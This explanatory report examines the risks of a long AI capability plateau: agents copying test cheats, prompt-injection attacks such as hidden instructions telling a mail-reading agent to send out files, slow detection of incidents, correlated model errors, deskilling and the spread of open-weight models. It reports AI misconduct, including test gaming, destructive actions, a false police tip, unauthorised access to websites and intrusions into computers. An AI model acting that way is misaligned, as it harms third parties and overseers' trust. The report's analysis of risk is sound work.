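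They could also choose models that resist it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that a different study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a model that resists in one setting may not do so in another. Every problem in Vaid's experiments contained a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly among unchanged models, but they don't measure how often it starts in real companies.

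Besides monoculture, Goemans and colleagues warn of cascading failures, which spread as agents in connected systems such as financial markets react to one another's mistakes.

### Old models and hidden instructions

A model's failure rate can rise because attackers learn how to make it fail. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A job applicant might add "recommend this candidate" to a résumé in white text on a white background. A thief might email a company instructions for the agent that reads its mail to send company files to an outside address. These attacks can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them.

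Programmers have known about this weakness since 2022. Developers have trained newer models to resist it, and companies can limit the damage by denying an agent access to private files when it reads material from strangers. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the problem might never go away completely. During a plateau, attackers could spend years testing hidden instructions against an unchanged model. They could then reuse a successful instruction against every agent built on that model.

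Companies may also keep using an old model to avoid breaking the agents they built around it, particularly if the new one is no more capable. And nobody can withdraw an old open-weight model.

The difference between versions can be large. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* compares two Claude models in coding tests where the testers wrote the start of the model's response. Claude Opus 4.6 took destructive actions in 40% to 48% of cases, and the newer Mythos Preview did so in 18% to 25%. These tests are meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates in normal use are far lower. Still, a company that kept the older model would miss any improvement in the newer one.

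### Slow detection

On 18 July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out, although the tip does not seem to have diverted police resources. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

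Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers several kinds of misbehaviour by Claude on real websites. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had accessed data that should have required a token or payment. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did little real harm.

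More serious incidents had also gone unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering files for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

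Anthropic had transcripts and skilled staff to search them. A small firm that uses agents for its bookkeeping may have neither, so it could discover a failure later or not at all.

How much harm a delay causes depends on what ends it. Suppose each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance that a victim will notice and complain. On average, about 1,000 failures will happen before the first complaint, however heavily people use the system. Heavier use only brings the complaint sooner. But if people discover the failures only in a yearly audit, or by chance as in August, ten times as much use means ten times as many failures before anyone notices. It also means ten times as many failures during the time a repair takes.

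### What incident databases show

Several public databases try to count AI accidents across the world. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in that database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Over roughly the same period, the share of American firms using AI grew by nearly 60% a year, by the Census Bureau's older measure. At first sight, accidents increased at about the same rate as use.

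The match may be a coincidence. Journalists write more about AI when their readers are interested in it, so the count could rise even if accidents did not. It could also fall once AI mistakes stopped being news. The databases contain many fake videos and harmful chatbot conversations because the public can see these. A wrong payment that a company quietly corrects will probably never appear. The Philadelphia tip became public only after Anthropic identified its own model as the source.

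One entry can also represent a single embarrassing answer or thousands of people harmed by the same system. Nobody knows how many tasks AI performs worldwide, so the number of entries can't be reliably converted into a failure rate. The databases are useful for learning what kinds of accident can happen, but much less useful for judging whether AI is becoming safer.

### How the rate can fall while the total rises

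Users would learn a lot from ten years with the same models, including which jobs not to give them. Reviewers could check the tasks most likely to fail instead of a random sample. If the riskiest 2% of tasks accounted for half of all failures, the reviewers in the opening example would catch 500 failures a day instead of 20, with no extra staff.

Developers would also add safeguards as accidents revealed the need for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly gaining access to the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It protects the company's own tests, but businesses could put similar checks on payments or file deletions.

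The software company that He and colleagues studied shows how all this can increase the total number of accidents. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer was producing about 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts, even though reverts had fallen by about a fifth as a share of the work.

The same can happen in the opening example. Suppose the organisation grows to ten million tasks a day, then removes the riskiest tenth, which caused half of the failures, leaving nine million tasks and 500 failures. An automatic safeguard blocks 80% of those failures, and the human reviewers, still checking at random, catch about 2 of the remaining 100. Each task is now 86% less likely to end in an uncaught failure than it was at the start, but there are 98 uncaught failures a day instead of 80. If the work then doubled, the organisation would have to halve the rate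 of uncaught failures just to keep their daily number the same, after it had made the easiest improvements.

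## What happens when firms come to depend on the same few models?

Firms that use the same AI model can all fail at once. Over a ten-year plateau, dependence on AI could also slowly reduce people's ability to do the work themselves and their influence over institutions that no longer needed their work.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. On average, ten fail each year, whether the causes are separate or shared. If the causes are separate, between 4 and 16 firms fail in nearly every year, and the chance that all 1,000 fail together is effectively zero. If every failure comes from one flaw in a model they all use, all 1,000 firms fail in one year out of 100 on average, and none fail in the other 99.

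A shared flaw does more harm than separate ones, even though the average number of failures is the same. If every bank's systems fail at once, customers can't pay with another bank's card and specialists aren't free to help with repairs, as they would be if only one bank had failed. The risk is also harder to notice. Firms with the shared flaw have a 90% chance of getting through a decade without trouble, so a period without failures while AI isn't improving would not show that they were safe.

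### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

Relying on the same model can harm firms even if the model doesn't fail. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan modelled two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, there are cases where each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

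For example, suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. If errors follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which small ranking mistakes are more likely than large ones, the average value of a hire is as follows:

| Choice | Average value of each firm's hire |
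|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | $124,100 |
| Only one uses the algorithm | $127,700 for that firm, $122,900 for the other |
| Both use the algorithm | $123,600 |

When two firms rank candidates with the same algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the second name on a list that may be wrong. If it made its own ranking, it would have another chance to spot a strong candidate whom the other firm had underrated.

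The loss here is only about 0.5%, and later work suggests that such losses are usually tolerable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Raghavan has also become less worried about the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that one shared algorithm would shut more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however firms rank them. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct. But they accept that a shared algorithm wastes information that several different ones would provide.

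Their argument about exclusion works best where the number of places is fixed. A lender, by contrast, can approve anyone whose score is high enough, so if every lender's model underrates the same borrower, that loan may never be made. Outages and faulty payments resemble the hiring model even less, because one firm's failure does not leave another firm better off by the same amount.

### How often different models make the same mistake

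Buying from different suppliers protects firms against shared mistakes only if the suppliers' models make different mistakes. Research suggests that they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap, with the models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time.

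This makes it less useful to ask several models and take the majority answer. In the Colombian test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem with a formula from survey statistics:

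**effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine models came from seven developers, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent.

People also tend to get the same questions wrong when the questions are hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human judges disagreed, and found that it explained only a small part of the shortfall. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from other research with different questions, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain,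 but it is too large to dismiss.

A low average correlation between models' errors can also hide the cases that matter most, where every model fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 developers a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that Chen predicted from how often pairs of models failed together. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems. It also depends on the question format, because at least one model nearly always picks the right option on a multiple-choice question, if only by luck.

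Firms often use one model to check another, so it matters how much a different supplier helps. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the calculation. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then:

**chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. Using one method of reading the models' internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. At those correlations, both models would be wrong 4.2% of the time if they came from the same family and 3.3% if they came from different ones. The benefit of using different families was smaller in their tests.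 Choosing a second model from another family cut the rate at which both accepted a false claim from 9.8% to 8.9% with that method, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a more accurate second model usually helped more than choosing a more different one.

A plateau could make shared mistakes more common. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As slower developers caught up with the leaders, partly through distillation, customers would have more suppliers to choose from, but the models themselves would perhaps be less varied.

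### When a shared supplier fails

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update caused CrowdStrike's security software to look for a 21st piece of data where there were only 20, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers failed. These were less than 1% of computers running Windows, but the disruption was severe because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next few days, and the insurance company Parametrix estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

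CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the update to a few customers first, and it later adopted staged releases. AI developers can do the same with new models and safety filters. A plateau would probably bring fewer big model changes, which would reduce one cause of simultaneous failure, but developers would still change the servers, filters and other software around the models.

Competing AI services can also share a supplier without their customers knowing. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects much of the world's web traffic, cut off many users from both ChatGPT and Claude, so a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

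On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down together. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that it fixed in about 34 minutes, though ChatGPT had more trouble later. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre, which also affected other companies that use the centre, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and the outages may have been a coincidence, but a customer could not have told from public information whether the three services were independent.

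How much a three-hour outage harms a firm depends on how heavily it uses AI. An office where people use a chatbot to polish emails loses very little. A company whose AI agents answer its customers and approve its payments may have to close until service returns, particularly if it no longer employs enough people to do that work.

### What financial regulators have said

Financial regulators have described this risk clearly but have little data on it. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported on how authorities monitor AI in finance. FSB (2025) highlights three aspects of reliance on a few AI suppliers, which are criticality (how much a bank needs the service), concentration (how many banks use the same supplier) and substitutability (how easily they could switch). *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*,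 a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, lists the separate danger that firms with similar models and training data could make the same market decisions. If they all decided to sell, prices could fall sharply even though every firm's systems were working.

Regulators told the FSB that they were still at an "early stage" in tracking these risks, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Reliance on outside suppliers was among the hardest to monitor, because data are scarce and suppliers disclose little. A bank may know which company supplies its software without knowing whose model the software runs on.

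In November 2025 European Union supervisors named 19 technology companies that they would oversee directly as critical suppliers to finance, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised Britain's financial authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It called for AI-specific stress tests and pointed out that Britain had not yet named any companies under its own rules for critical suppliers, which had been in force for a year.

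### Would more suppliers solve it?

Competition would help by making outages smaller, though they would happen more often. If the 1,000 firms were divided equally among four independent suppliers, each with a 1% yearly chance of failure, an average of ten firms a year would still lose service. But a year with a failure would usually affect 250 firms, and the chance that all four suppliers failed in the same year would be one in 100 million. The chance that at least one supplier failed would be about 4% a year, compared with 1% if all the firms relied on one such supplier.

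The Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI until 2030, while slightly weaker models become cheap and widely available. During a plateau, those weaker models would catch up, and many firms could probably choose among several that did their work equally well. Open-weight models would protect firms further, because a firm that runs its own copy can keep working when a supplier fails or goes bankrupt.

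Agents built around one model may break when they run on another, so a firm with a backup model has to test it regularly to be ready to switch. If one of four equal suppliers failed and all its customers switched, the other three would each need a third more computing capacity at once. Few companies pay to keep that much capacity idle, so the remaining suppliers' services could slow down or fail too. Interchangeable models can help in an outage, but they are a poor safeguard against shared mistakes, because models that succeed on the same tasks tend to fail on the same tasks.

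### Losing the skill to do without AI

Human workers are the backup that depends least on any supplier, but they are useful only while they can still do the work. As the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), designers automate the routine part of a job and leave the operator to take over when something unusual happens. The operator then needs more skill than before but gets less practice.

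The best-known evidence from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a tool in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of about a fifth.

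This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The doctors did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382 compared with 795) and may have been more tired or hurried. Their detection rate with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also lower than before the tool arrived. Randomised trials usually find that such tools raise detection, so the lower rate suggests that the patients or the workload differed. Loss of skill may explain part of the fall, but probably not all. Three months is too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear with practice.

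Experiments on learning are more conclusive. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints instead of answers, or no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. The harm largely disappeared for students with the hint-giving version. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test on the library, compared with 67% for the others. Both experiments were short, but they suggest that beginners have more to lose than experts, and that the harm depends heavily on the tool's design.

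### Fewer beginners

People also don't learn a job if nobody hires them to do it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even among workers at the same firm. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew.

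This is hard to interpret because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies were ending a hiring boom, so young programmers would have had a difficult time anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. Hiring could still have fallen among the youngest workers without showing up in their averages, and their data stop at 2024. The American evidence is worth taking seriously, but it does not establish how much of the decline AI caused.

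Undergraduate enrolment in American computing courses fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported by Business Standard, while overall undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, computing lost 18% of its undergraduates and 27% of its graduate students. Some of these students may have moved to fields where they will be more useful, but they chose during a period of rapid AI progress. If that progress stopped, the economy could need more programmers than they expected.

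A plateau could make the loss of human skill more harmful, because firms would still need experts for everything the models get wrong. If AI kept improving, it might eventually do the work that people had forgotten how to do.

In a profession where careers last 40 years and ages are evenly spread, a quarter of the members retire in a decade, and they are the ones with the most experience of working without AI. Suppose such a profession has 40,000 members and cuts its hiring of beginners from 1,000 a year to 500. After ten years, it would have 5,000 people with less than ten years' experience instead of 10,000. The profession might still look healthy, because it would still have senior staff who trained before AI. The shortage would reach the senior ranks later, and higher pay could not end it quickly, because new recruits would need years to gain the experience.

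An individual firm has little reason to train beginners, because training costs money and the beginners may then leave for a competitor. Each firm would prefer to hire people whom others have trained. Professional bodies and governments could share the cost of training, as many countries already do for doctors.

### Drills and supervision

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after it found an increase in handling errors. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

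Drills without AI could be fairly cheap for other firms. If AI raises output by 20%, working without it one day a month costs less than 1% of output. The pilots' results suggest that drills should include diagnosing problems as well as doing routine work by hand. Drills can preserve existing skills, but one day a month is unlikely to be enough for a beginner to learn them.

The old skills may matter less as people move on to supervising AI, at least where errors are easy to see. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems. Accountants have already made a similar change. Few now add long columns by hand, and their profession has not suffered for it. But an accountant can rely on a calculator to add correctly, whereas a supervisor of AI has to recognise plausible answers that are wrong. That is difficult to learn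 without having done the work, so supervision is less likely to replace the old skills where only an experienced practitioner would notice an error.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence while keeping their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do more, without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

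The argument is that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human writers and audiences. This dependence gives people some power, because workers can strike and officials can refuse orders. If AI can do the work more cheaply, competition pushes each company and government to use it, even if many of their leaders would rather keep people. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them.

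Losses in one area then make losses in others harder to resist. A company that earns money with few workers can spend some of it on lobbying for favorable laws and on media that make those laws popular. Citizens who rely on AI to follow public affairs may find it harder to see what is happening. Eventually, in this account, people still formally have votes and property but can no longer use them to change course.

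Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will keep improving until it can replace people in almost every role. A plateau would make that assumption false, but it would affect some steps in their argument much more than others.

| Step in the argument | With the AI of late 2026 and wider use | What would need more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes institutions to replace people | Likely in office work that AI already does well | Replacing most physical and expert work |
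| Institutions depend less on people | Possible in particular sectors | An economy or army that hardly needs people |
| People understand decisions less and contest them less | Possible wherever they let AI prepare or make decisions | Little, though better AI would speed it up |
| Losses in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another | Possible, but weaker while most people still have bargaining power | A loss large enough to affect all three at once |
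| People can no longer reverse course | Unlikely for society as a whole | Institutions that can run without human cooperation |

The complete version therefore seems unlikely if AI stops improving. Employers and governments would still need nurses, electricians, soldiers and many experts, so they would still have to bargain with them. A smaller version could happen in individual institutions. A benefits office, for example, might let AI agents decide claims. The staff who knew the rules would leave, their replacements would learn only to operate the system, and after some years nobody could explain why it rejected certain people. A minister could order the office to go back to human decisions, but it would have no one able to make them. The Government Office for Science lists human dependence on AI among the risks that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvements in capability.

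Competition among AI suppliers solves only part of this problem. Because the benefits office can switch suppliers, competition protects it from high prices or a supplier's political demands. But it doesn't help claimants, who cannot choose another office, or staff, because it also makes AI cheaper than employing them.

Supervision is a better answer if the supervisors have real power. An official who approves 500 automated decisions a day is formally in charge of them, but has about a minute for each and may need a manager's permission to overrule the system. Governments could check how often supervisors change a decision, how often they are right, and whether the office can process claims for a week with the agents switched off. Governments would have years to run these tests during a plateau, but the results would be most useful early, while the office still employed people who remembered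 how to do the work.

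## How fast would today's most dangerous capabilities reach everyone?

Criminals can download the same open-weight models that could keep firms running when a supplier failed. During a plateau, the most capable AI would stay the same, but more people would be able to use it without a developer monitoring them. How quickly that happened would depend on how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how fast the price of a given level of capability falls.

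### How far open models trail

Researchers usually express the lag between closed and open-weight models in months. They take an open-weight model's score on a test and find when a closed model first scored as high, so the lag depends on the test.

Some of the best measurements for hacking come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares models on 70 short tasks. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months.

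AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack step by step. On one range, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few ranges and none of them have active defenders. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months in 2025, so open models were gaining on the leaders even while the leaders improved quickly.

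Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure in October for the newer GLM-5.3. The estimate uses an Epoch AI index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack.

The lag looks shorter for general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

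These figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Questions from public benchmarks can leak into training data, and developers can tune a model to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on those that keep their questions private. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, although the two were about equal on AISI's short hacking tasks. Raschka points out that developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

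There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an assessment by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks too.

### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance seems to have fallen more slowly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is almost a threefold drop each year.

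Open models can already be far cheaper to use than the closed ones they match. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and, at advertised prices, would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that came out five months later. Hardware is not much of an obstacle either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't need a cloud company, which might have noticed what they were doing.

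### Early in the decade

Suppose that during a plateau an open model took ten months, the longest recent lag, to match the best closed models of late 2026, and developers then needed another year to make it run on a home computer. Anyone could have it by autumn 2028, with eight years of the plateau left. If both steps took three times as long, more than four years would still remain.

The developer of a closed model can restrict only the people who use that model. Once an open model is equally capable, anyone planning serious harm can switch to a version of it with the safeguards removed. Protections that depend on controlling access would therefore lose most of their effect early in the plateau, though they would still hinder casual offenders who use whatever chatbot is most convenient.

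Hacking gives a recent example of how long such limits last. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build entire sophisticated attacks by itself. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open model with similar abilities, arrived about five months after the announcement.

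Fasano and colleagues' post comes from Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but a government test supports its finding. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, and that the lag had broadly held since July. Limits on access delayed the spread of these capabilities by a few months, so Uren (2026) was that much too early in arguing in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open models already made such limits pointless.

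### What could hold followers back

Followers might not catch up if they hit the same obstacle that stopped the leaders, or if they lacked chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where the best open-weight models come from. According to Just Security, an American law and policy journal, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, partly because of this difference in computing power.

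In a plateau, a shortage of chips would matter less each year as long as training an equally capable model kept taking less computing power. A developer with a seventh of the computing power it needed would have enough in just under two years if the requirement continued to halve every eight months. But if training methods stopped improving when models did, the shortage could last all decade.

If developers kept their best models in-house, the abilities of those models would spread more slowly unless someone stole the weights. Followers learn partly by distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a leader's model, and this requires access to that model. Just Security cites a disclosure that DeepSeek employees worked around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers for this purpose.

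Companies might also stop publishing weights. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, and a company under financial pressure may not want to give away a model that was so expensive to make. A government could also forbid publication in its own country. Either change would slow the spread, but a single publisher anywhere could undo it, and people would keep using the models they had already downloaded.

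### Adaptation buffers

An adaptation buffer is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that governments should use this time to prepare, because they cannot keep a dangerous capability out of reach indefinitely.

Toner's argument depends on what a policy tries to control. Some policies apply to whichever models are currently the most capable, and training those takes enormous computing centres that are hard to hide. Other policies apply to a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The resources needed for that capability keep shrinking, so inspectors have ever more places to watch. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land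 is a suspect because soil contains traces of uranium.

If AI stopped improving, the capabilities of the best models would stay fixed. At first only the largest computing centres could train such models, but smaller ones could do so as training got cheaper. A law that covered only the largest training runs would miss more of the relevant models every year, even though AI was no more capable than when legislators wrote the law.

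Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and testers by recognising that a capability is coming before it fully arrives. Governments could use the time to train the operators of essential services, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner accepts that the buffer may still be too short, and that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes released models much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because attackers would already have the model. Better software around an old model could have this effect during a plateau.

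Buffers also overlap while AI is improving. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and each took three years to prepare for, defenders would always be working on six at once. In a plateau, no new ones would appear, though defenders would still have to use the time well to prepare for those that already exist.

### What limits on access buy

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) explains why controls can weaken even if no government relaxes them. In Sytsma's model, each potential user compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, the capability becomes worth acquiring for more users. Export controls and rules for cloud companies raise the cost, which deters users for whom the capability was barely worthwhile. As the cost continues to fall, the capability becomes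 worth acquiring for them again.

A simple calculation, separate from Sytsma's model, shows how much time this might buy. If a control makes a capability m times as expensive to acquire, and the cost falls f-fold each year, then:

**delay in years = log(m) ÷ log(f)**

| Control multiplies the cost by | Delay if costs fall 2.8-fold a year (training) | Delay if costs fall 13-fold a year (use) |
|---|---|---|
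| 2 | 8 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 2.2 years | 11 months |
| 100 | 4.4 years | 1.8 years |

Making a capability 100 times as expensive delays its spread only twice as long as making it ten times as expensive. Even the longest delay in the table lasts less than half of a ten-year plateau.

Enforcement meanwhile gets more expensive. If monitoring one organisation costs $1 million a year, a government can watch ten AI developers for $10 million, but watching 10,000 organisations would cost $10 billion. Sytsma therefore recommends methods whose cost grows slowly with the number of people to watch, and defences that focus on what an attacker needs besides a capable model. For example, a regulator that inspects makers of synthetic DNA has the same number of companies to visit however many people have such a model.

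In a follow-up to "AI as Normal Technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill learned by doing the work. These may stay scarce long after the models are everywhere. A hacker, by contrast, needs little more than a computer and a target with a flaw, so defenders have to find and fix the flaws.

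### Restriction or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Nuclear controls could target enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and the main techniques for building it are well known. To keep a capability away from everyone who might misuse it, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A government that relied on these restrictions would have no other defence if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limits on access might help in the short run.

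They also doubt that a model can recognise misuse. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they note that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud. Email filters and secure browsers work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

One of their precedents is encryption. The American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and officials eventually rolled the restrictions back, and online banking now depends on encryption. This is a weak precedent for the most dangerous uses of AI. Encryption mostly protects people, so its spread made them safer, but the spread of a model that can help design a pathogen may not.

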